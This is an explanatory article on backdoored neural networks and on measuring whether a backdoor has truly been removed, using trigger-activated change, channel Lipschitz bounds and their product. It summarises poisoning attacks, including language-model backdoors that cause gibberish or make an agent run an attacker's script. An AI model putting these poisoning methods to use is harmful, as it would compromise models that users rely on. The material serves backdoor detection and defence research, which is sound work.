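# Measuring a backdoored model's internal response to its trigger to check whether the backdoor has been removed

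## Backdoors, their removal, and why a low attack success rate is not proof

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a neural network give an output chosen by an attacker whenever a particular feature, the trigger, appears in its input. Without the trigger, a backdoored model behaves like any other. The trigger can be a sticker in a photograph, a rare string of characters or a style of writing. People who suspect a backdoor usually try to remove it from the finished model, because training a new one is expensive. To check whether the removal worked, they usually feed the model triggered inputs and count how often the attacker's output still appears. A count near zero is encouraging, but several different conditions inside the model can produce it, and the backdoor is gone in only one of them.

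In *BadNets*, an early image example, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of US street signs that mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign whenever the stop sign had a small sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on ordinary signs dropped by less than 1%, so a customer who tested the model on their own held-out photographs would have had no reason to reject it.

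In language models, the trigger can be a piece of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models to write gibberish after a trigger string. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). A hundred of these documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

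### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Both attacks work by poisoning the training data. In the image case, the attacker adds the trigger to some of the training pictures and changes their labels to the attacker's chosen class, called the target class. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) calls this dirty-label poisoning, in contrast to clean-label poisoning, which leaves the labels correct and is harder to notice. The training procedure can stay standard. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors, and on dirty-label examples the trigger predicts the wrong label, so a network that detects the trigger makes fewer training errors.

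*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples can fail to plant a backdoor on its own but plant a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The model learns which feature goes with the odd behaviour by contrasting the poisoned examples with the clean ones.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) exactly solves a small model of a backdoor attack, in which a single neuron with a quadratic term is trained on two clusters of points. The attacker shifts a share π of one cluster by a trigger of strength α and relabels the shifted points. If the neuron can adapt the direction to which it responds, the poisoned points turn that direction towards the trigger, and the neuron learns to detect it. The α needed for a given success rate grows as π^(−1/4) for this adaptive neuron,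 compared with π^(−1/2) for a linear classifier, which cannot adapt. Cutting the number of poisoned examples a hundredfold therefore requires a trigger about three times as strong for the adaptive neuron, compared with ten times for the linear classifier. Accuracy on clean points changes only in proportion to π², so the change is very small when π is small.

### What the usual scores count

Researchers report a backdoored model's clean accuracy, which is the share of ordinary inputs it handles correctly, and its attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of triggered inputs on which it gives the attacker's chosen output. When the output is text, researchers have to decide what counts as success. In a second experiment, where the backdoor switched the model from English to German, Souly and colleagues counted the triggered generations that switched language.

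Both numbers describe only the model's output. Between input and output, a network has a sequence of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The results are the layer's activations. A common choice of function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a unit can output zero on a given input. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, each layer's units are grouped into channels. All units in a channel apply the same small filter at different places in the image, so a channel is roughly a map of where one visual pattern occurs. The trigger response is the difference between a model's activations on an input with the trigger and on the same input without it.

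### Ways of removing a backdoor

Erasure here means any procedure that tries to remove a backdoor from a trained model. One such method, pruning, deletes parts of the network that are barely active on ordinary inputs. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) ran clean inputs through three backdoored networks, ranked the channels of the last convolutional layer by average activation and deleted the least active first, stopping once clean accuracy had fallen by about 4%. The attack success rate fell from 99% to 0% on a face recogniser, from 77% to 13% on a speech recogniser and from 98% to 35% on a traffic-sign detector.

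Fine-tuning briefly continues training on clean, correctly labelled data. On the same three tasks it lowered ASR to 0%, 44% and 92%, so the attack stopped working on the face recogniser, but fine-tuning had almost no effect for the traffic signs. Pruning followed by fine-tuning did better, lowering ASR to 0%, 2% and 29%. Results for fine-tuning also vary widely with the set-up. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) reports that it left an ASR of 1.5% in BackdoorBench, a widely used test suite, but 37% in the paper's own experiments, which used a closely related network and a smaller share of poisoned images.

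A third approach reconstructs the trigger. The defender searches for an input pattern that sends many different inputs to one class, adds that pattern to clean inputs, and trains the model to give the correct labels anyway, a step called unlearning. Its success depends on how accurately the trigger is reconstructed, and Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* that current methods do not recover all of a backdoor's features.

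### Three conditions behind an ASR near zero

Attack success rate (ASR) is computed from a classifier's decisions. The classifier picks the class with the highest score, so a change in the scores has no effect on ASR if the same class still scores highest.

At the last layer, each class's score is the dot product of its weight vector with the activations, plus a constant. On a clean image, the correct class outscores the attacker's target class by some margin m. Adding the trigger shifts the activations by d, the trigger response, which raises the target class's score relative to the correct one's by (w_target − w_correct)·d. The target class overtakes the correct one only if this amount exceeds m. Abad and colleagues analysed backdoored image classifiers similarly and found that the average shift raised the target class's score a great deal and the other scores very little.

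An ASR near zero after erasure shows only that the model now assigns almost none of the triggered test images to the attacker's class. The model may have stopped responding to the trigger, so that d is about zero, which is what a defender wants. But d may also be as large as before, with the later weights no longer carrying it to the attacker's class. Or the push may still be there, in its old direction, but too small to overcome the margin. For example, if the margin is 6 and erasure reduces the push from 9 to 5, the attack on that image now fails, just as it would if the push had fallen to 0.

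These conditions seem to occur in practice. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, applied six erasure methods to image classifiers carrying seven different backdoors. Two of the methods, SAU and FST, ended with almost the same average ASR, 2.1% and 2.4%, but activations on triggered images remained much closer to those of the original backdoored model after FST than after SAU. FST resets the network's final layer to fresh values before fine-tuning, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that this mostly interrupts the path from the response to the output. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) notes that a single channel can likewise respond to the trigger but have little connection to the output, or strongly influence the output but have nothing to do with the trigger. A response that is cut off from the output or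 too weak to change it may not stay that way, and researchers have made many repaired models regain their backdoors.

ASR can also miss a backdoor whose effect has changed. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) covers language-model agents that received one backdoor and later a second. Its outcome categories include rerouting, in which the first trigger causes the second backdoor's action. Someone counting only the original action would record the first backdoor as removed.

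### Why clean data can leave the route intact

Fine-tuning on clean data can fail to remove a backdoor because clean data do not activate it. Gradient descent changes each weight according to how much a small change in it would alter the error. The weights leading out of a channel affect the error only through that channel's activation, so if the activation is zero on every clean input, the gradient for those weights is zero. The gradient for the weights leading into the channel is also zero, because ReLU is flat below zero and a small change in them leaves the activation at zero. Liu and colleagues gave this explanation in 2018 for why fine-tuning failed in their experiments, and *BAN* (2024) repeats it. More clean data may not help. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024), fine-tuning on all the available clean examples steadily improved performance on clean inputs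 but left the weights in the region where the backdoor worked.

This can happen even when a channel is not completely inactive. For example, a classifier might have two neurons in its last hidden layer, with activations z₁ and z₂, and output "positive" when w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ > 0. For positive examples, z₁ lies between 0.1 and 1 and z₂ between 0 and 0.1; for negative examples, these ranges are negated. So z₁ is a strong signal of the class and z₂ a weak one. An attacker wants to make the classifier label positive examples as negative, using a trigger that sets one of the activations to a positive constant k.

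Classifying clean positives correctly requires a positive w₁, so raising z₁ would only support the correct answer. The trigger therefore has to work through z₂, and w₂ has to be negative. Every clean example is still classified correctly as long as w₂ stays above −w₁. With w₁ = 1, w₂ = −0.4 and k = 3, clean accuracy is 100%. A triggered positive example scores z₁ − 1.2, which is always below zero, so ASR is also 100%.

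Suppose the backdoored network is now fine-tuned on clean examples with the hinge loss, a standard training objective. Each example that still counts towards the loss moves each weight in proportion to the matching activation. Those activations average 0.55 in size for z₁ and 0.05 for z₂, so w₂ moves in the right direction, but at the start it moves eleven times more slowly than w₁. In a network trained from scratch on clean data, with both weights starting at zero, w₂ could never become negative and no such backdoor could form. In the backdoored network, whether the backdoor is removed depends on how far w₂ moves before training stops. If training stops at w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −0.07, a triggered positive example scores 3z₁ − 0.21, which is above zero for every possible z₁, so ASR has dropped from 100% to 0%. Yet z₂ responds to the trigger exactly as strongly as before, and because w₂ is still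 negative, that response still pushes the score towards the attacker's class. A stronger trigger, with k = 30, would flip two-thirds of the positive examples again. Further training would eventually raise w₂ above zero, and the trigger could then no longer push the score towards the attacker's class, but ASR under the original trigger would be 0% both before and after that change.

Large language models show a similar persistence, though the cause is less clear. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of a 4-billion-parameter model so that file paths containing a certain company name would make it download and run an attacker's script. They then turned the model into a command-line agent with three further stages of training, all on clean data. ASR, measured as the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts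 produced the malicious command, was 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after the three stages. None of these stages was meant to remove the backdoor. Clean training can weaken a backdoor, however, as ASR slowly fell when Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text.

Some backdoors use channels that clean inputs also activate. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) reports that the same attack, trained with different settings, produced backdoor neurons that were also active on clean inputs, and that pruning followed by fine-tuning then failed. Liu and colleagues had already built an attack that forces clean and triggered inputs to use the same neurons. This let fine-tuning change the weights the backdoor relied on. On traffic signs, fine-tuning brought ASR down to 42%, compared with 92% for the ordinary attack, but on speech it did slightly worse than against the ordinary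 attack. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) found the same sharing after clean-label poisoning in spiking networks, which compute with brief pulses. Pruning that lowered clean accuracy by no more than 4 points left ASR unchanged in several cases and never cut it by more than 28 points. A search limited to channels that are silent on clean data would miss backdoors like these.

### The models to compare, and who has them

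Any network's activations change somewhat when a trigger such as a sticker appears in an image, so a trigger response needs a baseline for comparison. Researchers therefore compare three models: the backdoored model, the repaired model produced from it by erasure, and a clean reference model that never had the backdoor. The repaired and clean models both handle clean inputs correctly, and neither gives the attacker's output when the trigger appears, so their outputs look alike. Measuring internal responses to the trigger shows whether the repaired model also resembles the clean one internally or still resembles the backdoored one.

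The best clean reference is what Xu and colleagues call a never-poisoned twin. It has the same architecture, training schedule and random seed as the backdoored model, but is trained on the unmodified original of each poisoned example. Making one requires knowing which examples the attacker altered. If that is unknown, an independently trained clean model of the same design can be used instead, though this adds variation between training runs. Even a never-poisoned twin differs from the backdoored model in more than the backdoor, because training on different data changes weights throughout the model.

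Some studies also test a best case for erasure. Min and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on inputs that carry the real trigger but have their correct labels, which they call exact purification. This provides the training signal that clean data lack, but only someone who already has the trigger can use it.

An ordinary defender has much less to work with. They have the suspect model, any repaired version they make from it, and usually a small set of clean examples (Zhu and colleagues allowed their defenders 5% of the training data). They do not have a clean reference model, and if they did, they would have little reason to repair the suspect one. They also do not know the trigger, so they cannot compute ASR or measure the trigger response. Liu and colleagues ran into this problem with pruning. ASR collapses once enough channels are removed, but a defender cannot see when that happens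 and has to rely on clean accuracy. With language models, the defender does not even know what form the trigger takes. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists a specific word, a textual style and a syntactic pattern among the possible triggers for a backdoor that switches off a model's refusals.

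## Trigger-activated change: measuring what the trigger does to each channel

Researchers who study backdoor removal usually plant the backdoor themselves, so they know the trigger and can measure the model's response to it directly. The usual measure is trigger-activated change (TAC), which Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* to find which channels of a backdoored network react to the trigger. Other researchers have since adopted TAC, sometimes with a different formula.

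### How to compute it

The procedure starts with a set of N test images. Each image goes through the network twice, once as it is and once with the trigger. At the chosen layer, each run gives one feature map per channel, which is a small grid of numbers. The researcher subtracts one map from the other, position by position, and reduces the differences to a single number by taking their Euclidean norm (square them, add them up, take the square root). If the trigger changes one position by 3, another by 4 and the rest not at all, the norm is 5. The average of these norms over all the images is the channel's TAC:

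TAC_k = (1/N) · Σ ‖F_k(x) − F_k(δ(x))‖₂

Here F_k(x) is the map that channel k produces for image x, and δ(x) is the same image with the trigger.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* works with differences in activations, on the grounds that activations on triggered inputs depend on the rest of the input as well as on the trigger. Comparing each image with and without the trigger removes most of the image's own contribution.

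In Zheng and colleagues' formula, F_k is the channel's output before the ReLU function, whereas *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* uses the output after it. Suppose a trigger raises a unit from −5 to −1. The change is 4 before the ReLU but zero after it, because ReLU turns both numbers into zero and the next layer receives the same input either way. Measuring before the ReLU therefore picks up responses that currently have no effect but that a stronger trigger might push above zero.

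### What the measurements found

Zheng and colleagues measured TAC in a ResNet-18, a common convolutional classifier, that they had trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They backdoored it with the BadNets attack, using a 3×3-pixel trigger that covers less than 1% of each image and one target class for all triggered images. In some layers, a few channels had a far higher TAC than the rest, and Zheng and colleagues regard these as the likely backdoor channels.

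Most of the outliers also had an unusually high channel Lipschitz bound (UCLC). This is an upper bound on how strongly a channel can amplify a change in its input, and it is computed from the weights alone. Deleting the channels with the highest UCLC cut the attack success rate from 100% to 1.4% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points. This is only indirect evidence that the high-TAC channels carry the backdoor, because Zheng and colleagues chose which channels to delete by UCLC, not TAC.

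Their experiment had no clean model to compare with. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the same formula to compute TAC for 512 channels in clean models and in models backdoored by several different attacks. TAC was substantially higher in the backdoored models, even though many attacks aim to make the trigger invisible to people or to hide triggered images among clean ones in the network's activations.

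Both papers present TAC as a research tool, not a defence, because a defender does not have the trigger. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) call it an "oracle metric" in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, and try to estimate it from clean data instead. To evaluate defences, they also rank neurons by their true TAC and check how many of the top ones each defence finds. Apart from the trigger, which is the only secret input, TAC requires clean images and access to the model's activations, but not the poisoned training data, so someone who learned the trigger from a real incident could compute it.

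### Average size or average direction

The three versions of TAC in use differ in what they average. Zheng and colleagues average the norm of each change, so every change counts as positive. Iwahana and colleagues subtract a single neuron's clean activation from its triggered activation and average the signed differences. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, a 2026 paper on language models, does the same for all of a layer's activations together, giving one average vector per layer.

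Suppose a channel is a single number, and the trigger changes it by +2 on one input and by −2 on another. The average of the norms is (2 + 2)/2 = 2, while the signed average is (2 − 2)/2 = 0. If the trigger had changed the channel by +2 both times, both averages would be 2. The signed average is never larger in size than the average of the norms, and the gap between them reflects how much the response varies from input to input.

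The signed version suits the most common kind of backdoor, in which one fixed trigger leads to one target class. Iwahana and colleagues justify averaging by arguing that the same trigger tends to activate similar neurons in different inputs. They focus on the last hidden layer, where the vector of signed averages estimates the trigger response d from the previous section. Adding this vector to an image's clean activations and applying the final layer's weights approximately predicts the model's output on the triggered image. An average of norms cannot do this, because it does not record whether a channel's activation rose or fell.

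But the signed version can miss a working backdoor. Zheng and colleagues also tested an "all-to-all" attack, in which the trigger moves each image to the next class, and class 9 becomes class 0. Suppose the response in the last hidden layer points from each image's own class towards the next one, in proportion to the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. Over ten equally common classes, these differences add up to zero, because each weight vector is added once and subtracted once. The signed average would then be zero in every channel even though the attack worked perfectly. Averaging separately for each original class avoids this problem, as does the version with norms.

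A trigger that appears in different places can cause a similar loss. If the trigger raises one position in a channel's 4×4 map by 4, and that position is equally likely to be any of the sixteen, the norm of the change is 4 for every image, so the average of the norms is 4. Averaging the changes first gives 0.25 at each position, and the norm of that average map is only 1.

The norm version has the opposite weakness, because it also counts changes with no consistent direction. If adding a sticker shifts a channel up by 0.3 on half the images and down by 0.3 on the other half, the average of the norms is 0.3, even though the sticker has no systematic effect on the channel. Computing both versions makes sense because they use the same recorded activations.

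For language models, the researcher also has to choose which activations to compare, because inserting a trigger word makes the prompt longer and the tokens of the two prompts no longer line up. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* uses the activation at the last token, which every prompt has, and averages over 50 examples. The resulting vectors have a direction as well as a size, so the paper can compare the responses to different triggers. They also don't require convolutional channels. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* could not apply the channel-based definition to its vision transformer, which is not built from them.

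### Two repairs with the same attack success rate

Unlike ASR, TAC shows which channels respond most to the trigger. For example, suppose a backdoored classifier has three channels in its last hidden layer, each reduced to a single number. Their activations are (1.0, 0.2, 0.5) on a clean image and (1.1, 4.2, 0.5) when the trigger is added. The changes are therefore 0.1, 4.0 and 0, so the second channel is the most likely to be involved in the backdoor.

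Suppose the target class's lead over the correct class is −2 times the first activation plus the second, with a weight of zero on the third. On the clean image, the lead is −2.0 + 0.2 = −1.8, so the correct class wins. With the trigger, the lead is −2.2 + 4.2 = +2.0, so the attack succeeds.

Repair A changes the weights leading into the second channel, which reduces the channel's response to the trigger from 4.0 to 0.1. Repair B leaves those weights unchanged and sets the channel's outgoing weight to zero.

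| Model | Activations with trigger | Response per channel | Target's lead with trigger | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | (1.1, 4.2, 0.5) | 0.1, 4.0, 0 | +2.0 | yes |
| Repair A | (1.1, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.1, 0.1, 0 | −1.9 | no |
| Repair B | (1.1, 4.2, 0.5) | 0.1, 4.0, 0 | −2.2 | no |

If all test images behave like this one, ASR is zero after either repair, and both models still classify the clean image correctly. The scores slightly favor Repair B, because the target class is further behind. Only TAC shows that the second channel still responds to the trigger as strongly as before.

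This matters because a repaired model's weights may well change again. Min and colleagues point out that people often fine-tune purified models further for their own tasks. In Repair B, the attack on this image returns once the second channel's outgoing weight rises above about 0.52, whereas in Repair A that weight would have to rise from 1 to more than 7.3. If the fine-tuning data included a few triggered examples with the attacker's label, training would quickly undo Repair B, because the gradient for an outgoing weight is proportional to the channel's activation, which is still 4.2 on the triggered image.

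The example also shows that models with identical outputs can have different TACs. Suppose a third repair set the second channel's incoming weights and constant to zero, so that the channel always output zero. The model would give the same outputs as Repair B on every input, but the channel's TAC would be 0 instead of 4.0. Zheng and colleagues' own pruning method also works on the incoming side, so it lowers the TAC of every channel it removes. A high TAC after erasure means that the trigger detector is still there, but it doesn't show whether anything downstream uses it.

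If the second channel were in the middle of a deeper network, comparing its TAC with measurements at later layers could show where a repair had cut the route from the trigger to the output. After Repair B, the channel would still have a TAC of 4.0, but the next layer's response to the trigger would fall to whatever the other channels passed on.

### Why zero is the wrong target

Clean models also respond to triggers, so even a perfect repair would leave TAC above zero in some channels. A yellow sticker on a stop sign has edges and a colour and covers part of the sign, and any good image classifier has channels that react to such things. A response is practically unavoidable in the first layer, which computes weighted sums of pixels. A trigger that changes the pixels also changes those sums, unless the weights happen to cancel the change exactly. A model with no response at all would be unable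 to detect features that it may need for ordinary images.

Some backdoors that failed to form give an idea of how large the leftover response can be. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* trains ResNet-18 models with different shares of images poisoned by BppAttack, whose trigger slightly reduces the number of colour levels in an image. On Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised classes, the model with 5% poisoned images had an ASR of 73.6% and a TAC of 59.2 in the last convolutional layer. With 0.3% poisoned images, ASR was 1.0% and TAC was 0.4. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the model with 5% poisoned images had an ASR of 98.4% and a TAC of 32.4, while the model with 0.3% had an ASR of 4.7% and a TAC of 10.6.

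TAC was much lower on both datasets when the attack had mostly failed, but it was 0.4 on one and 10.6 on the other, so no fixed threshold would work for both. The 10.6 is also hard to interpret by itself. It could be an ordinary reaction to the changed colours, or part of it could come from a backdoor that the model had partly learned. Telling these apart requires measuring TAC on the same images in a clean model trained without the trigger.

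A repaired model can respond less to the trigger than a clean one, because exact purification trains the model to ignore the real trigger and a clean model gets no such training. The sensible target for most repairs is therefore the response of a clean reference model. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* expresses this comparison as a ratio, dividing the backdoored model's TAC by the clean model's.

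### Measuring before and after erasure

A fair comparison changes only the model and keeps everything else the same:

1. Choose test images that neither training nor erasure used, and leave out those that already belong to the target class. Zheng and colleagues leave them out when they compute ASR, so TAC and ASR then describe the same images.
2. Add the same trigger to every image in the same way. Some attacks use a stronger trigger at test time than in the training data. For Adap-Patch on CIFAR-10, *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* measured an average pixel change more than three times as large at test time (6.8 against 2.1, as a Euclidean norm). The test-time version is the one to use, since it is the one that an attacker would show the model.
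3. Run both versions of each image through the backdoored model, the repaired model and at least one clean reference model, with the same preprocessing.
4. Record activations at the same layers, and always on the same side of the ReLU.
5. Keep the result for each channel and each image, and not just an overall average.

The last step matters because a backdoor can occupy very few channels. The DFBA attack edits a trained model's weights and uses a single channel per layer. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* reports a TAC of 413 for DFBA on CIFAR-10, compared with 2 to 15 for the other attacks. In an average over 512 channels, a single channel with a TAC of 413 adds only about 0.8. Averaging over images can also hide a backdoor's response. A mean of 1 could come from a response of 1 on every image, or from 10 on one image in ten and 0 on the others. The second pattern suggests a backdoor that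 still reacts under certain conditions.

The result also depends on which layer is measured. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* warns that measuring only the last convolutional layer can understate a backdoor whose most responsive channel is in another layer. When an erasure method has mainly changed the last layers, earlier layers are an obvious place to look for what remains of the backdoor.

Channels are easy to match between the backdoored and repaired models because the second was made from the first. Channel 37 usually has the same role in both, at least if the repair was light. In a clean model trained separately, channel 37 may detect something else, because the order of channels within a layer is arbitrary. When comparing against a clean model, it is safer to sort each model's TAC values from highest to lowest and compare the sorted lists, or to compare the maximum and the average.

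TAC also varies between training runs. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* retrained models for four attacks on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds each, and the standard deviation of TAC was typically about 17% of the mean. Some of this variation may reflect how well the backdoor formed. For WaNet, the one of these attacks that slightly warps the image, ASR ranged from 64% to nearly 100% across seeds, and weaker backdoors generally left smaller traces inside the model.

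A repaired model starts from the weights of the backdoored model, so comparing the two does not mix in differences between separate training runs. Those differences do affect comparisons with a clean reference and general claims about an erasure method. Training several clean models with different seeds gives a range of normal responses, and repeating the whole experiment, from planting the backdoor to erasing it, shows whether the method works reliably.

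Suppose the most responsive channel has a TAC of 4.0 in the backdoored model, and the highest TAC in each of five clean models is between 0.3 and 0.6. A repaired model whose highest TAC is 0.5 responds to the trigger about as strongly as a clean one. If its highest TAC is 1.5, the repair has removed most of the response, but the model still responds more than twice as strongly as any clean model, even if its ASR is zero.

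## Why the size of the response can mislead

TAC, the average change that the trigger causes in a channel, is an unreliable way to compare the strength of backdoors from different attacks. The backdoor works almost every time in some models with a small TAC and mostly fails in some with a larger one. Most of the evidence comes from *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (October 2026), which also proposes a corrected measure.

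### Ten attacks measured in the same way

The study covers ten attacks and four image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette). It uses three architectures (ResNet-18, an older convolutional network, VGG-16, and a small vision transformer), but most of its results are for ResNet-18. Nine of the attacks poison the training data, and each has two ResNet-18 models per dataset, one trained with a higher share of poisoned images and one with a lower share. The tenth attack, DFBA, edits the weights of a finished model and adds one model per dataset, for a total of 76 ResNet-18 models.

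The purpose was to find out how visible backdoors are. For each model, the study measures how much the trigger changes the image, how clearly triggered images separate from clean ones in the last hidden layer, and how far the backdoor is concentrated in particular channels. TAC belongs to this last group, which the study calls parameter measures. The TAC it reports is the highest of any channel in the final convolutional layer. These are some of the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

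| Attack | Poisoned images | ASR | Highest TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFBA | none | 100% | 413 |
| WaNet | 5% | 98.5% | 10.7 |
| BadNets | 0.3% | 100% | 8.03 |
| Adap-Patch | 5% | 30.1% | 6.44 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.3% | 92.2% | 3.94 |
| BadNets | 5% | 100% | 3.90 |
| Grond | 5% | 92.9% | 2.43 |
| Narcissus | 0.3% | 98.9% | 2.15 |

DFBA's TAC is 170 times Grond's, although both backdoors work on more than 90% of images. The Adap-Patch model with 5% poisoned images has a higher TAC than four of the working backdoors in the table, but its backdoor fails on most images.

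Some of these differences come from the triggers, since a trigger that changes the image more will usually change the activations more. That cannot explain the differences within the two pairs of rows that share an attack. For BadNets, cutting the share of poisoned images from 5% to 0.3% doubled TAC and left ASR at 100%. For Adap-Patch, the model with the higher TAC has a much lower ASR, possibly because Adap-Patch also puts the trigger on some training images and keeps their correct labels, so a network can learn to detect the trigger without always assigning the image to the target class. Each row is a single training run, so the numbers would change with another random seed, but a doubling is well outside the usual variation of about 17%.

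### Why the same attack can need a large or a small response

In the last hidden layer, the trigger's push towards the target class is the sum of every channel's change multiplied by its weight. One channel that changes by 4 with a weight of 1 gives a push of 4, and so do 64 channels that each change by 0.25 with a weight of 0.25. The highest TAC is 4 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, but the attack works equally well in both.

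Xu, Liu and colleagues designed the Grond attack after noticing that other backdoor attacks leave a few conspicuous channels. After each round of training, they find the channels whose weights could amplify a change in the input unusually strongly and replace those weights with the layer's average. Over many rounds, this spreads the backdoor from a few channels to many. For each of ten other attacks, they found that deleting every channel above some TAC threshold removed the backdoor and kept accuracy on clean images high. But deleting the high-TAC channels of a Grond model lowered that accuracy, so the backdoor and the ordinary task seem to share channels.

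The scale of a channel is also arbitrary. Multiplying a channel's incoming weights and bias by 10 makes its activation after the ReLU ten times as large. Dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels the effect on the rest of the network, so the model gives the same output on every input, but TAC is still ten times as large. A TAC of 4 therefore has no fixed meaning, and comparing TAC between architectures is especially risky. DFBA had an ASR of 100% on CIFAR-10 in both ResNet-18 and VGG-16, but *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* reports a TAC of 413 for ResNet-18 and 5.67 for VGG-16.

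Removing a backdoor can also change the scale of a channel's activations. FT-SAM, a fine-tuning method that Xu, Liu and colleagues tested, shrinks unusually large weights. If it shrinks the weights leading into a channel while the weights leading out grow, the channel's trigger-activated change (TAC) falls by more than its effect on later layers does.

### The channel Lipschitz bound

The channel Lipschitz bound (UCLC) of Zheng and colleagues can supplement TAC. It uses only the weights to estimate how strongly a channel could respond to any change in the image.

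The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify the difference between two inputs. For the function 3x, the constant is 3. A layer that computes weighted sums with a matrix W magnifies changes in some directions more than in others, and its largest factor is called the spectral norm, σ(W). ReLU never magnifies a difference. When functions follow one another, the constant of the whole chain cannot exceed the product of the separate constants. For channel k in layer l, this gives

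UCLC_k = ‖w_k‖ · σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) · … · σ(W_{l−1})

where w_k contains the weights leading into the channel, and the other factors belong to the earlier layers. Those other factors are the same for every channel in a layer, so Zheng and colleagues compare channels within a layer by their own weights alone. They treat batch normalisation, a rescaling step that often follows a convolution, as part of the same layer.

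Such bounds can be far too high, because the formula assumes the worst case at every layer, even when no single change can cause all of them at once. Suppose the first layer multiplies changes in direction a by 10 and changes in direction b by 0.1. In the second layer, channel P reads only direction b, with a weight of 10, and channel Q reads only direction a, with a weight of 5. The bound is 10 × 10 = 100 for P and 10 × 5 = 50 for Q. But P can multiply a change by at most 0.1 × 10 = 1, while Q can reach 50. The bound for P is therefore 100 times too high, and the bounds rank P above Q even though Q is more sensitive. *BAN* objects more generally that Lipschitz constants have to be approximated in practice, that estimates from data tend to be too high, and that Zheng and colleagues do not fully work out how one channel's constant relates to that of the whole network.

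UCLC can also be too low for convolutional layers. The full matrix of a convolution is very large, so Zheng and colleagues rearrange the channel's small filter into a matrix and use the spectral norm of that. For example, a 3×3 filter of ones with a single input channel becomes a row of nine ones, which has a spectral norm of 3. But if every pixel in the input rises by 1, each output away from the edges rises by 9, so the computed number is a third of the true one. In practice, UCLC is therefore an approximation and not a guaranteed upper bound.

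Whether UCLC finds backdoor channels depends on the attack. Zheng and colleagues deleted every channel whose UCLC was more than three standard deviations above its layer's average. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average ASR from 98.7% to 2.8% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points. When Xu, Liu and colleagues applied the same method to their own models, it left an ASR of 49% for BadNets, 98% for Narcissus and nearly 100% for Adap-Blend. Iwahana and colleagues also report that the existing substitutes for TAC, including UCLC, often agree poorly with TAC.

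A model with a working backdoor can have a lower UCLC than a clean model. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, the highest UCLC on CIFAR-10 was 6.09 in the clean model and 3.60 in the Grond model with 5% poisoned images. Grond resets high-UCLC channels during training, so its lower value is unsurprising. But on CIFAR-100, the BadNets, Blend and DFST models with 5% poisoned images were also below the clean model, and all three had an attack success rate of at least 99.7%.

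### Combining TAC and UCLC

A channel with a high UCLC may be sensitive to something other than the trigger, and a channel with a high TAC may just be reacting to a conspicuous trigger, as it would in a clean model. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* combines the two measures in the TAC-UCLC product (TUP):

TUP_k = (TAC_k in the backdoored model ÷ TAC_k in a clean model) × UCLC_k

The clean model is trained on the same dataset, and both TACs use the same images and the same trigger. Dividing by the clean model's TAC removes the part of the response that comes from the trigger's size. Suppose two channels have these values:

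| Channel | TAC, backdoored | TAC, clean | Ratio | UCLC | TUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| B | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 6 | 7.2 |

Channel B has a higher TAC and UCLC than channel A. But the same channel in the clean model responds to the trigger almost as strongly, so most of B's response is normal for a model without the backdoor. Channel A responds eight times as strongly as the same channel in the clean model, and TUP ranks A first.

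TUP is also more stable. Across the retrained models for four attacks, TUP typically varied by about 7% between random seeds, compared with about 17% for TAC and UCLC. TUP ranked the four attacks in the same order every time, whereas the UCLC ranking from one run was almost useless for predicting the ranking in another.

However, TUP divides a value for channel 37 of one model by the value for channel 37 of another, and the two channels may detect different things. If channel 37 is nearly inactive in the clean model, the ratio can be very large for that reason alone. TUP is also more sensitive to arbitrary scaling than TAC. Multiplying a channel's incoming weights by 10 raises both its TAC and its UCLC tenfold, so TUP rises a hundredfold, even if the outgoing weights are reduced to match and the model's outputs stay the same.

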